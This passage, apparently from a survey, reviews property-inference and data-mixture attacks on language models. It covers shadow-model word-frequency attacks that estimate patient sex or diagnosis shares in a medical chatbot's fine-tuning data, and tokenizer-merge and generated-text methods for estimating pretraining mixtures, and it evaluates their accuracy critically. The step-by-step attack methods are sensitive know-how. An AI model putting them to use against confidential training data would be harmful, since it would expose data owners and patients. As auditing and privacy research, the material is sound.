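1. Draw training sets with known shares of women from those dialogues. Huang and colleagues used seven shares, from 20% to 80% in steps of 10.
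2. Fine-tune shadow models on these sets exactly as the owner fine-tuned the target. They trained five or six for each share.
3. Have every shadow model write about 100,000 texts per prompt, and record the share of texts that contain each word.
4. Keep the words whose frequency is most strongly correlated with the share of women.
5. Fit a predictor $g$ that turns the frequencies of those words into a share. They used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.
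6. Measure the same words in the target's output and apply the predictor.

With $d$ chosen words, and $\mu_v$ the share of the target's texts that contain word $v$, the estimate is

$$\hat{r} = g(\mu_{v_1}, \mu_{v_2}, \ldots, \mu_{v_d})$$

Training shadow models can correct a distortion in the output. Suppose the output of a fine-tuned model is about two-thirds women, whatever the training data contained. The shadow models will have the same distortion, and if a few words still follow the true share, the predictor can use those and ignore the rest. The attacker only counts words, so nobody has to label any texts. However, 35 to 42 shadow models would take very roughly 300 to 900 hours on a single graphics processor, based on the running times that Huang and colleagues give.

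### Whole dialogues or replies only

In the experiments on patients' sex, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each target model on 6,500 dialogues, of which 30%, 50% or 70% came from women. They drew three different sets for each proportion and repeated the experiments with three base models, Llama-1, Pythia and Llama-3. Llama-1 and Pythia came out before ChatDoctor, so neither could have been pretrained on its dialogues, while Llama-3 came out later. The attacker's own dialogues came from the rest of the ChatDoctor collection, so they matched the fine-tuning data about as closely as an attacker could hope.

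They also trained every target in two ways, with the loss on either whole dialogues or only the doctors' replies. The table gives the average error in percentage points. I added the last row using simple arithmetic.

| Base model and method | Whole dialogues: 30% women | 50% | 70% | Replies only: 30% women | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, generation | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 36.5 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
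| Llama-1, word frequency | 3.4 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 11.4 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| Pythia, generation | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 46.8 | 23.5 | 10.3 |
| Pythia, word frequency | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 22.0 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Llama-3, generation | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 23.6 | 5.8 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3, word frequency | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 10.7 |
| Always guess 50% | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Whole dialogues do leak the proportion of women in the fine-tuning data. Women make up 64% of untuned Llama-1's output, but made up close to 30% after it was fine-tuned on data with 30% women. The generation attack's errors average 1 to 4 percentage points, compared with 13 for always guessing 50%. By Suri and Evans's formula, the attack on Llama-1 at a true share of 30% gave as much information as seeing roughly 600 of the 6,500 records.

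The smallest errors are less reliable. In a separate run on Llama-3, also with whole dialogues and a true share of 30%, the same attack gave an average estimate of 35.5%, an error of 5.5 percentage points instead of 0.6.

With replies only, the generation attack fails. Its average errors are 18 points for Llama-1, 27 for Pythia and 14 for Llama-3, so an attacker would have done better to guess 50% every time. The error for Llama-1 was only 1.5 points at a true share of 70% because the model's output was near 70% whatever the true share. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, repeated the experiment on nine Llama-1 models with the same three true shares. The estimates were on average 17 points from 50%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, so the output was about two-thirds women whether women made up 30% or 70% of the training data.

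This happens because the loss never includes the patients' messages. The model is trained to answer patients, so when an attacker asks it to write as one, it relies mostly on what it learned in pretraining. However, the share of women in its output doesn't exactly match the base model's. Pythia's error of 46.8 points at a true share of 30% means that its output was about 77% women, well above the 68% that untuned Pythia produces. So an attacker can't correct the estimate by measuring the base model and subtracting the difference.

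Using word frequency cuts the worst error for Llama-1 from 36.5 percentage points to 11.4. By the same formula, this is about as accurate as sampling 15 records, compared with fewer than 2 for the generation attack and 5 for guessing 50%. Averaged over the three shares, the word-frequency attack beats guessing 50% for Llama-1 and Llama-3 (about 9 points against 13) and matches it for Pythia.

Part of the predictor's accuracy may come from the choice of test cases, because the true shares of 30%, 50% and 70% were all among the seven that the shadow models had used. For Llama-3 at 50%, the reported error has a mean of 3.3 points and a standard deviation of 4.7, which is what three errors of 0, 0 and 10 would give. Three other settings have nearly the same figures. The predictor seems to have been choosing the closest of the seven shares, and Huang and colleagues did not test it on a share between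 them, such as 34%.

They also tried two simpler attacks. In the first, they asked the model what percentage of the patients were women. Pythia gave no answer, and the Llama models' answers were about as inaccurate as always guessing 50%. The second used shadow models but replaced word frequencies with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. A model trained mostly on women's dialogues should assign them higher probabilities, but the estimates for Llama-1 were off by as much as 35 percentage points.

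A hospital that wants only a question-answering chatbot has no obvious need to train on patients' messages. Training on replies only and training on whole dialogues produced replies of almost identical measured quality, with Llama-1 scoring 0.838 and 0.842 respectively. However, the score is a crude measure, since Llama-1 scored 0.846 in the 2026 rerun without any ChatDoctor training.

### Why more samples don't help

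An attacker who counts invented patients faces two kinds of error. Let $q$ be the share of women in everything the model would write in response to the prompts, and $m$ the number of usable texts. The expected squared error of the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{r} - r)^2\big] = (q - r)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{m}$$

The second term is sampling error, which comes from seeing only some of the possible output. If the output matches the training data at $q = r = 0.3$, then 500 usable texts give a standard error of

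$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{500}} \approx 0.02$$

or about two percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many texts. At 6,000 texts, the most that three prompts with 2,000 continuations each could yield, it is 0.6 points.

Sampling alone should produce an average error of about 1.6 percentage points with 500 generated texts. This fits the results of Huang and colleagues, who measured an error below 2 points for Llama-3 trained on whole dialogues. With 1,000 texts, the error was below 4 points for all three base models. The attack therefore needs few queries, and a query limit would have to be very strict to prevent it.

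The first term is bias, which doesn't depend on $m$, so generating more texts narrows the attacker's confidence interval without moving it toward the true proportion. For Llama-1 trained on replies only, $q$ was about 0.665 when $r$ was 0.3. The attacker's 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 62% to 71% with 500 texts, and from 65% to 68% with 6,000.

An attacker cannot tell from the count alone whether it is accurate, and agreement between several prompts does not establish accuracy either. Averaging across prompts removes only the errors that differ between them, such as those caused by wording. For Llama-3 with whole dialogues and 50% women, the estimates from three prompts were off by 1.5, 2.2 and 5.2 percentage points, while their average was off by 1.3. If the same tendencies from pretraining affect the output of every prompt, all the estimates will be about two-thirds women.

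To detect the bias, the attacker needs a model whose training data they know, such as a shadow model. The hospital can exploit the same weakness by changing the sampling temperature, training the model further towards a chosen ratio or resampling the data, all of which change $q$.

### Words that follow the share of women

Huang and colleagues published the words the word-frequency attack selected, with the correlation between each word's frequency and the share of women in the shadow models' training data. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, and −1 means one falls as the other rises.

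| Base model | Whole dialogues | Replies only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | female (0.96), she (0.95), his (−0.96), prostate (−0.93) | scanty (0.82), spotting (0.79), ovaries (0.78), reluctant (0.77) |
| Pythia | female (0.97), male (−0.93), scrotum (−0.94) | bothering (0.82), smear (0.75), pelvic (0.74), football (−0.74) |
| Llama-3 | female (0.98), erectile (−0.93), males (−0.94) | particular (0.85), quit (−0.81), cigarette (−0.77), nifedipine (−0.79) |

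When a model is fine-tuned on whole dialogues, the words are obvious choices. About five are enough for Llama-1 and Llama-3, so an attacker could probably write the list by hand.

When a model is trained only on doctors' replies, most of the pronouns disappear and the signal comes instead from the topics doctors discuss. "Spotting" and "scanty" describe menstrual bleeding, and a "smear" is a test for cervical cancer. Advice to quit smoking is more common in the output of models trained on more men, and nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, may follow the same pattern. These words can reveal the share of women in the training data even though the model was never trained to write women's messages.

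The words "reluctant", "bothering" and "particular" have a less obvious connection with sex. The attack searches a very large vocabulary using only 35 to 42 shadow models, so some unrelated words will appear to fit. Even if none of 10,000 words had any connection with sex, the best of them would reach a correlation of about 0.6 across 35 models by chance. The correlations for whole dialogues are far above that level, while those for replies only exceed it by a much smaller margin. A predictor that relies partly on words that matched by chance will do worse on a new model.

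The best number of words for replies only also varied widely between models. It was under 5 for Llama-1, 30 to 35 for Llama-3 and 65 to 75 for Pythia. Huang and colleagues found these numbers by comparing estimates with the true shares, which an attacker doesn't know. An attacker could instead hold back a few shadow models and use them to choose the number of words.

All of this assumes the attacker knows which base model the hospital downloaded. Huang and colleagues tested the attack without this knowledge by training shadow models on Llama-3 and attacking Llama-1. They report only a small effect for targets trained on whole dialogues, as one would expect if the signal lies in words like "his" and "female". For targets trained only on replies, the error rose from about 7 points to 20, whether the true share was 30% or 70%. (The main results give 11.4 instead of 7 for the 30% case.) Always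 guessing 50% would also give an error of exactly 20 points in both cases, so there is no sign that the attack still extracted anything. A hospital that trains only on replies and doesn't name its base model therefore makes this attack much harder, at least for an attacker who guesses the wrong model.

### Diagnoses, and the trouble with childbirth

A hospital might care more about hiding its mix of diagnoses than its ratio of men to women. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned another set of models on 50,000 ChatDoctor dialogues and estimated what proportion concerned mental disorders, digestive disorders and childbirth (including pregnancy and infertility). They ran only the generation attack on these models, because it is hard to build a matched set of auxiliary data for several diagnoses at once.

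Each diagnosis had only one true share, so a model could match it by chance. The rows marked "None" show the no-target baseline, which comes from the untuned base model. Errors are again in percentage points.

| Base model | Fine-tuning | Mental disorders (true share 5.1%) | Digestive disorders (12.7%) | Childbirth (10.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | None | 3.5 | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| | Replies only | 2.6 | 3.9 | 8.0 |
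| | Whole dialogues | 1.8 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Pythia | None | 1.8 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| | Replies only | 1.8 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| | Whole dialogues | 1.9 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3 | None | 3.5 | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| | Replies only | 1.4 | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| | Whole dialogues | 0.6 | 1.8 | 4.6 |

Training only on doctors' replies protects information about diagnoses less than information about sex, presumably because doctors discuss the diagnosis there. For Llama-3, the error in estimating the proportion of digestive disorders was the same with or without this restriction.

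Pythia's figures for mental disorders show why the baseline is necessary. Its error after fine-tuning was 1.9 points, but untuned Pythia was off by 1.8, so the small error is not evidence of a successful attack. Llama-1's figure is also unreliable, since in the 2026 rerun the error after training on whole dialogues was 2.9 points, not much better than the 3.5 without fine-tuning. The most accurate figure came from asking Llama-1 what percentage of patients had digestive problems. Its answer was within 0.2 points of the truth, but this was almost certainly luck, since its answer for childbirth was off by 9.2.

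The attack failed to estimate the proportion of childbirth cases accurately for any base model. Only 0.3% of the texts generated by untuned Llama-3 mentioned childbirth. After fine-tuning on whole dialogues, 10.6% of which involved childbirth, the estimate reached about 6%. An attacker who compared the two figures would correctly infer that childbirth was much more common in the fine-tuning data than in the base model's output, but would still estimate its share at little more than half the true value.

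Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had made the models less likely to generate text about a sensitive topic, so the models' initial estimates were too far from the true proportion for fine-tuning to correct. Their results don't fit either part of this explanation very well. Llama-1 and Pythia, which had only been pretrained, generated text about childbirth almost as rarely as Llama-3 did. And before fine-tuning, Pythia's error was about the same for digestive disorders and childbirth, but training on whole dialogues cut it to 1.8 points for digestive disorders and only to 6.2 for childbirth. Perhaps people with questions about pregnancy seldom open with "I have a medical question", in which case the prompts would miss them. Prompts with other openings could test this.

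### Other calculations, other topics

The 2026 rerun also covered a new dataset, MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical value. The target was the share of examples that used CKD-EPI, a formula for kidney function, and the true shares were 3%, 5% and 7%. The base model was Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. This time Huang and colleagues included a constant guess of 5% for MedCalc-Bench and 50% for ChatDoctor.

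| Method | MedCalc-Bench: whole text | Answers only | ChatDoctor: whole dialogues | Replies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 1.04 | 20.75 | 3.5 | 18.1 |
| Word frequency | 0.92 | 0.85 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Constant guess | 1.3 | 1.3 | 13 | 13 |

The ChatDoctor results are close to those from 2025. On MedCalc-Bench, an error of one point is only slightly better than the constant guess. The true shares fell in a narrow range, which left little room to do better, so this is weak evidence that the attacks work on a new kind of data. The MedCalc-Bench results are stronger evidence that the generation attack generally fails when the model is trained on answers only, since its estimates were again useless in that setting.

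The prompt may have contributed to that failure. Simple requests for a medical calculation mostly produced body mass index, so the researchers told the models that were trained only on answers to avoid it. Forbidding the most common calculation raises the share of every other calculation, including CKD-EPI.

Wang and colleagues came closest to a test outside medicine, using tweets about five political topics, including climate change and abortion. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 tweets under differential privacy, had it write new ones, and used a language model to label the new tweets by topic, stance and sentiment. The estimated shares stayed close to the true ones at every privacy setting they tried. Labelling the original tweets gave almost no error, so the labeller was reliable enough.

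The estimates were easier to get right in this experiment because the owner of the data wrote the prompt and published the output. An outsider would have to guess how to make the model write such tweets. Wang and colleagues also did not report what Llama-3.1-8B would have produced without fine-tuning. That comparison matters more for the share of tweets with negative sentiment, which a general model might match by accident, than for the share about abortion, which it is unlikely to match that way. *LLMSurgeon* (2026) estimates topic shares for whole pretraining corpora, where no untuned model is available for comparison.

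## Estimating the mixture of a pretraining corpus

A pretraining corpus can contain trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and scientific papers in dozens of languages. Developers of leading models rarely disclose how much of each they used. Outsiders have estimated the proportions from a model's released tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and from the text that the model generates.

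Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, define the *data mixture* as a list of weights, one for each domain, that add up to 1. If domain $i$ has weight $k_i$ and its texts follow the distribution $P_i$, the model trains on

$$P_k = \sum_i k_i P_i$$

A domain's weight can differ greatly from its share of the text the developer collected. Many multilingual models use temperature sampling, which raises each language's share to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Google's mT5 was trained with $T = 3.33$. At that value, a language that makes up 10% of a two-language collection would supply 34% of the training text.

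### What the order of merges reveals

Most current language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single bytes, which in English text are mostly single letters. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens within the words of a training text and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, which can be 200,000 tokens or more. For example, if "t" followed by "h" is the most frequent pair, "th" becomes a token, and a later round might merge "th" and "e" into "the".

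The software tokenizes new text by applying the same merges in the same order, so a tokenizer normally comes with its merge list. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025), developers of major commercial models publish their tokenizers so that customers, who pay by the token, can check the count.

*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2024) shows that a tokenizer's merge list contains information about the mixture, because each merge joins a pair that was at least as frequent as every other pair at that point. For example, the 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break, which suggests that the mixture contains a lot of code.

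Suppose a corpus contains only languages A and B. Per thousand pairs of letters, "th" occurs 30 times in A and 2 times in B, while "de" occurs 5 times in A and 28 times in B. If A's share of the text is $a$ and BPE merged "th" first, then

$$30a + 2(1-a) \ge 5a + 28(1-a)$$

This simplifies to $51a \ge 26$, so A makes up at least 51% of the text. Suppose BPE then merged "de" ahead of "an", which occurs 20 times in A and 6 times in B. Now $5a + 28(1-a) \ge 20a + 6(1-a)$, so A makes up at most 59%. Two merges narrow A's share to between 51% and 59%, and a real tokenizer has tens of thousands.

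Hayase and colleagues' method extends this to many categories:

1. Collect sample text for every language or domain that the corpus might contain.
2. Apply the tokenizer's merges to the samples one at a time. Before each merge $t$, count how often every pair $p$ occurs in each category $i$, and call this count $c_{i,p}^{(t)}$.
3. For each merge, write one inequality for every rival pair $p$, where $m$ is the pair that BPE actually merged:

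$$v^{(t)} + v_p + \sum_i \alpha_i c_{i,m}^{(t)} \ge \sum_i \alpha_i c_{i,p}^{(t)}$$

4. Find the shares $\alpha_i$ that make the total of all the $v$ terms as small as possible.

The $v$ terms allow for error, since the samples are not the text that trained the tokenizer and the inequalities could otherwise contradict one another. Every quantity is a weighted sum, so this is a linear program, a type of problem with well-established solution methods. The full program has too many inequalities to solve at once, so the solver starts with a few and repeatedly adds those that its current solution violates. Solving the program took up to a day for each commercial tokenizer.

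### Tests on known mixtures

Hayase and colleagues trained 100 tokenizers for each kind of mixture, giving each tokenizer 10 gigabytes of text in random proportions. They compared the linear program with two simpler estimates. One uses the fact that a tokenizer needs fewer tokens to encode the kinds of text that were most common in its training data. The other assigns each token in the vocabulary to the category where it is most common, then counts the tokens in each category. The table shows their results for five-category mixtures, converted to typical errors in percentage points.

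| Method | Natural languages | Programming languages | English domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Encoding efficiency | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| Counting tokens by category | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Linear program | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.3 |

The method does best on natural languages because their vocabularies are very different. English books, Wikipedia and web pages use largely the same words at slightly different frequencies, so a small error in the counts has a larger effect on the estimated shares.

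The sample text in this test came from the same collections as the tokenizers' training text, which made the task easier. Hayase and colleagues also trained tokenizers on web pages in ten languages and counted pairs in Wikipedia articles. The typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7, still far below the 12 points of a random guess. For tokenizers that start from characters rather than bytes, as those of Llama, Mistral and Gemma do, the typical error was about 0.9 points even when the sample and training text came from the same collections.

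A newer method uses a token's number in the vocabulary, which reflects when BPE created it. In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that a token's frequency falls as this number rises, and does so in much the same way across very different corpora. They use this pattern to estimate each token's frequency, then divide that frequency among the categories where the token occurs. In their tests, which used sample text from different collections, their method had a mean relative error of about 3% for languages, compared with 9% for the linear program. The linear program's error for domains was 15%.

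However, every mixture in those tests had equal shares, so guessing equal shares without looking at the tokenizer would have produced no error. The test on the tokenizer of SmolLM, an open model with a published corpus, is more informative because one source supplied 87% of the text and another only 1.6%. The new method's error on that test was about 6%, compared with 9% for the linear program.

### Commercial tokenizers as of 2024

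Hayase and colleagues applied the linear program to tokenizers that companies had released by 2024, with 116 categories. These are some of the estimates, next to what developers had disclosed about the models:

| Tokenizer | Estimate | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99% English, including 15% books | English web pages linked from Reddit |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% code, 3% non-English text | Text and code |
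| GPT-4o | 39% non-English text, 7% books | More multilingual than earlier models |
| Mistral Nemo | 47% non-English text | Designed for multilingual use |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 58% code, 39% English | Very little |
| Llama 1 | 23% books, 11% English web pages | 82% web pages, 4.5% books |

Most of the agreement in this table is weak evidence, since anyone who had read OpenAI's announcements could have guessed that GPT-2's data were English and GPT-4o's more multilingual. The tokenizers add precise figures, but for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude there was nothing to compare them with. The method had a more specific success with Llama 1. Meta, its developer, had said that the Wikipedia part of the data covered 20 languages written in Latin or Cyrillic script, and the method estimated the shares of Chinese, Arabic and Hindi at 0.0% each.

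The estimate of Llama's domains, however, is far from the published recipe. The method counts only English pages as "web", but even if all the code and foreign-language text it found were web pages too, the total would be 62%, not 82%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture from the model, with more books. The method may also be at fault. Llama's tokenizer is one of the character-based kind, and English domains are the hardest categories to separate. The method found between 7% and 26% books in every tokenizer they studied, including GPT-2's, whose data did not deliberately include any. Carefully filtered web pages may have pair frequencies closer to those of books than the sample web pages did, which would push all these estimates up. (OpenAI did find some books in GPT-2's data, so the estimate isn't necessarily wrong.)

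### When a tokenizer describes some other corpus

Even a perfect estimate describes the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that developers usually train the tokenizer separately, on a smaller dataset that is only "ideally representative" of the model's. When the two datasets differ, the vocabulary can include tokens that rarely or never appeared in the model's training data. These "glitch tokens" can make the model produce garbled text.

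Developers also reuse tokenizers. GPT-3 uses GPT-2's, GPT-4 uses GPT-3.5's, and Meta built Llama 3's by adding 27,744 merges to the 100,000 in GPT-3.5's. An estimate from Llama 3's full merge list would mostly describe OpenAI's data, so Hayase and colleagues analysed only the merges Meta added. They estimated that 48% of the text used to learn those merges was non-English, whereas Meta had said that non-English text made up just over 5% of the model's training data. The added merges probably reflect which languages Meta wanted to tokenize more efficiently.

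Developers can keep using an old tokenizer for several generations of models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* that GPT-5 still used GPT-4o's vocabulary, so the estimate of 39% non-English text may be well out of date for GPT-5.

### Counting domains in generated text

A model's own output avoids this problem because it depends on the model's training data. The simplest approach is to generate texts, use a classifier to label each one "code", "books" or "web", and count the labels.

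In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) estimated the pretraining mixtures of two small models whose true mixtures were known. They generated 2,048 texts from each model, starting each text with one random token, and got close to the true shares of most sources. The main error was in distinguishing Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, from C4, a filtered selection from it. They also showed that generated text keeps the distinctive features of the dataset the model was trained on. A classifier that identified which of three web datasets a text came from was 89.8% accurate on real texts and 89.2% accurate on texts generated by models trained on those datasets.

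Several things can still distort the count. One is the prompt. *LLMSurgeon* compared six styles of prompt on OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It scored results by overlap, the percentage of the mixture that an estimate assigns to the right domain:

$$\text{overlap} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\alpha_i - \hat{\pi}_i|$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the true share of domain $i$ and $\hat{\pi}_i$ is the estimate. Neutral prompts gave an overlap of 94%, while prompts about coding and prompts asking for explanations each gave 23%. But on Amber, another open model, neutral prompts did worse than conversational ones, with an overlap of 79% against 92%. An auditor who did not know Amber's mixture could not have told which estimate to trust.

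Post-training, which turns a raw model into a chat assistant, causes a more basic difficulty. When Mansour and Heckel gave chat models a single token, the models replied with greetings such as "Hello, how can I help you?" These greetings don't reveal how much code or how many books the developer used in pretraining.

Even with a raw model, counting texts measures each source's share of documents rather than its share of tokens. Documents average 477 tokens in C4 and 1,235 in DCLM-Baseline, another web dataset, so a corpus with equal numbers of tokens from each would contain about 2.6 times as many documents from C4 as from DCLM-Baseline.

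The classifier also makes mistakes, which may not cancel out. Suppose 90% of a model's texts resemble web pages and 10% resemble books. If the classifier mistakes 10% of web texts for books and 20% of book texts for web pages, it labels $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 17\%$ of the texts as books. Estimates for small domains are distorted most, because even a small fraction of a large domain can contain more texts than the whole of a small one.

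### Data Proportion Detection

Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, proposed a way to get from the shares in generated text to the shares in the training data:

1. Give the model only its start-of-text token and have it generate many texts, without restricting it to the likeliest words.
2. Classify the texts and compute each domain's share, $\gamma_i$.
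3. Use a "data mixing law", a formula fitted to earlier training runs that predicts a model's loss on domain $i$ from its training mixture, and solve it backwards.

The mixing law has the form

$$\text{loss}_i \approx c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\alpha_j\Big)$$

where $c_i$, $k_i$ and $t_{ij}$ are fitted constants. Liang and colleagues set $\gamma_i = \exp(-\text{loss}_i)$, which gives

$$\hat{\alpha} = T^{-1}\beta, \qquad \beta_i = \log\left(-\frac{\log\gamma_i + c_i}{k_i}\right)$$

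where $T$ is the matrix of the constants $t_{ij}$.

The proposed proof of the link between $\gamma_i$ and loss wrongly equates the probability of a whole domain with the probability of one text. A model may write code 20% of the time even though any particular program is extremely unlikely. At 3.7 bits per token, a text of only 20 tokens has a probability of about $2^{-74}$, far smaller than any domain's share. Loss also depends on how predictable a domain is, so a rare but repetitive kind of text can have a low loss.

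Liang and colleagues didn't test the third step, because nobody had fitted the constants for a large language model. They tested the first two on MAP-NEO 7B, an open model, using 100,000 texts and a classifier that was over 90% accurate. The estimated shares were accurate for Common Crawl and code, the largest domains, but not for the others. Many of the texts were jumbled web-page code that didn't clearly fit any category.

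### Correcting the classifier's mistakes

LLMSurgeon, published in May 2026, replaces the mixing law with a correction for the classifier's errors:

1. Train a classifier on 5,000 reference documents from each domain.
2. Run it on other documents whose domains are known. Record in a table $C$ the average probability, $C_{ij}$, that it gives to domain $j$ when the document really comes from domain $i$.
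3. Have the target model generate texts from neutral prompts, and average the classifier's probabilities over them to get $\bar{p}$.
4. Find the mixture that would have produced those averages, given the classifier's known errors:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \big\| C^\top \pi - \bar{p} \big\|^2, \qquad \pi_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \pi_i = 1$$

In the example with web pages and books, the auditor sees 17% books and knows both error rates. If the true share is $b$, then $0.1(1-b) + 0.8b = 0.17$, so $b$ is 10%.

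The correction assumes that the model's code looks like real code and its books like real books, even if it writes them in different proportions. The correction also needs domains that the classifier can tell apart. In the example, a one-point error in the observed share becomes a 1.4-point error in the estimate, because the program divides by $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$. If the classifier called 50% of books and 45% of web pages "books", the same error would grow to 20 points. When LLMSurgeon treated C4 and Common Crawl as separate domains, the overlap for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 fell from 95% to 42%.

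The most controlled test used small GPT-2 models that the researchers trained themselves on three mixtures of seven sources. The last column is a no-target baseline, the overlap from guessing equal shares for all seven sources.

| Mixture | Web | Books | Other | LLMSurgeon | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 40% | 20% | 40% | 75.6% | 82.9% |
| Book-heavy | 10% | 70% | 20% | 50.2% | 44.3% |
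| Web-heavy | 75% | 2% | 23% | 87.5% | 53.6% |

LLMSurgeon clearly beat the guess only on the web-heavy mixture. On the book-heavy one, which is the kind of unusual mixture an auditor would most want to detect, it assigned half the data to the wrong domains. The paper attributes this to overlap between domains, but C4 and Common Crawl together made up only 10% of the data, so confusing them could account for at most five points of the error.

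### Better than a guess?

On released models with published mixtures, LLMSurgeon scored much higher. The next table compares it with simpler estimators on six broad domains. One runs membership inference on documents from every domain and counts the hits, and the table shows the best of 11 such methods. Another is the classifier's raw count. The last column shows the overlap from guessing Llama 1's published mixture for every model.

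| Model | Membership inference | Raw count | LLMSurgeon | Llama 1's recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 (7B) | 40.1% | 93.4% | 95.1% | n/a |
| OLMo-1B | 48.1% | 92.8% | 94.5% | 90.7% |
| OLMo-2 | not reported | not reported | 89.2% | 86.1% |
| OLMo-3 | not reported | not reported | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| Amber | 41.6% | 77.4% | 78.9% | 81.2% |

The wide lead over membership inference means little, because most of the 11 methods did no better than guessing equal shares, which would score 35% on Llama 1, 36% on OLMo-1B and 42% on Amber. The raw count is a fairer comparison, and the correction improved on it by less than two points for these models.

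Using Llama 1's mixture as the estimate for the four other models was about as accurate as using LLMSurgeon, doing better on two and worse on two. Developers of general-purpose models tend to use mostly web pages, so an outsider who knows this can already guess most of the mixture. LLMSurgeon's score of 95% on Llama 1 itself is more impressive, but its reference documents came from SlimPajama, which descends from a public reconstruction of Llama 1's data. Few other models' training data would match the reference documents so well.

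High overlap can also hide large errors in small domains. LLMSurgeon estimated Llama 1's share of web pages almost exactly, at 81.6%, but put scientific papers at 0.07% instead of 2.5%. For OLMo-3, it put books at 3.4% when the true share was 12.6%, an error that would matter to an author worried about copyright.

Finer categories were harder still. With 17 domains, the overlap for three models was between 62% and 66%, compared with 52% for guessing equal shares. With 87 programming languages, the overlap was 30% for StarCoder, a model for writing code. The method found no Java or JavaScript, which together made up 23% of the data, and estimated Python's share at 27% when it was actually 9%. The tokenizer method separated programming languages far better, though in an easier test with fewer languages and closely matched samples.

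### Auditing a secret corpus

If a developer keeps its mixture secret, outsiders can't measure the error of an estimate. They also can't confirm that their categories cover everything in the corpus. LLMSurgeon has to divide all the generated text among the domains it knows, so it would assign text from any other domain, such as medical records, to one of those. If the developer changed the mixture during training, as many now do, there may be no single correct mixture to estimate.

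Comparing the estimates of two methods is only a partial check on either. For Llama 1, LLMSurgeon estimated the share of books at 4.5%, and the tokenizer method estimated it at 23%. The published recipe supports LLMSurgeon's estimate, at least for the model's own data. Without that recipe, an auditor would know only that the two estimates disagreed.

Outside estimates are more useful for narrower questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues classed 46.6% of the Chinese tokens longer than two characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary as polluted, mostly by online gambling and pornography. GPT-4's vocabulary contained no such tokens. BPE creates a long token only if its text is frequent, so the polluted tokens are good evidence that OpenAI had not thoroughly cleaned the Chinese text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer. They also estimated that pages related to one adult-film performer made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's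 Chinese training data. That figure is much less certain because it assumes that the tokenizer's data matched the model's, which only OpenAI could check.

Rare tokens can also help show whether a particular source was in the corpus. For example, OpenAI's tokenizers include the token "davidjl", part of a Reddit user's name, and its presence is hard to explain unless their training text included Reddit data. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) found that such tokens provide most of the evidence about whether a tokenizer's training text included a given dataset, while the order of merges provides little.

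An auditor could also compare models' estimates to decide which model to examine first. LLMSurgeon replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of a GPT-2 model's training text with toxic material, and its method estimated 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%, which ranks the models correctly. But every estimate was two to three points too high, and the paper reports no result for a model without toxic text. An estimate of 3% might therefore mean that a corpus contained no toxic text.

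Audits of tokenizers depend on developers continuing to publish them. Anthropic kept the Claude 3 tokenizer closed. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) points out that software can tokenize text without the merge list, so developers could withhold it. But withholding only the list would not prevent an audit, because Hayase and colleagues can reconstruct it from a vocabulary whose tokens are numbered in order of creation.

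## Reading the subject of fine-tuning from weights and activations

An outsider trying to learn what was in a pretraining corpus has only the finished model to study, but one trying to learn about fine-tuning data can also study the original model if it is public. For example, if a hospital fine-tunes a public model on its dialogues to make a chatbot, an attacker with the chatbot's weights can compare them with the original model's. Most of what the two models share comes from pretraining, and the differences come from the hospital's dialogues.

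Many models are published in both base and fine-tuned versions. Meta released the weights of the base and chat versions of Llama 3, and DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and the base model it was trained from. Neither company published the fine-tuning data.

A fine-tuned model differs from the original by billions of small, unlabeled weight changes. Researchers have tried to work out what the fine-tuning data was about by looking for text that would have caused the same changes, and by running both models on the same text and comparing their internal activations.

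### Finding text that would have caused the same change

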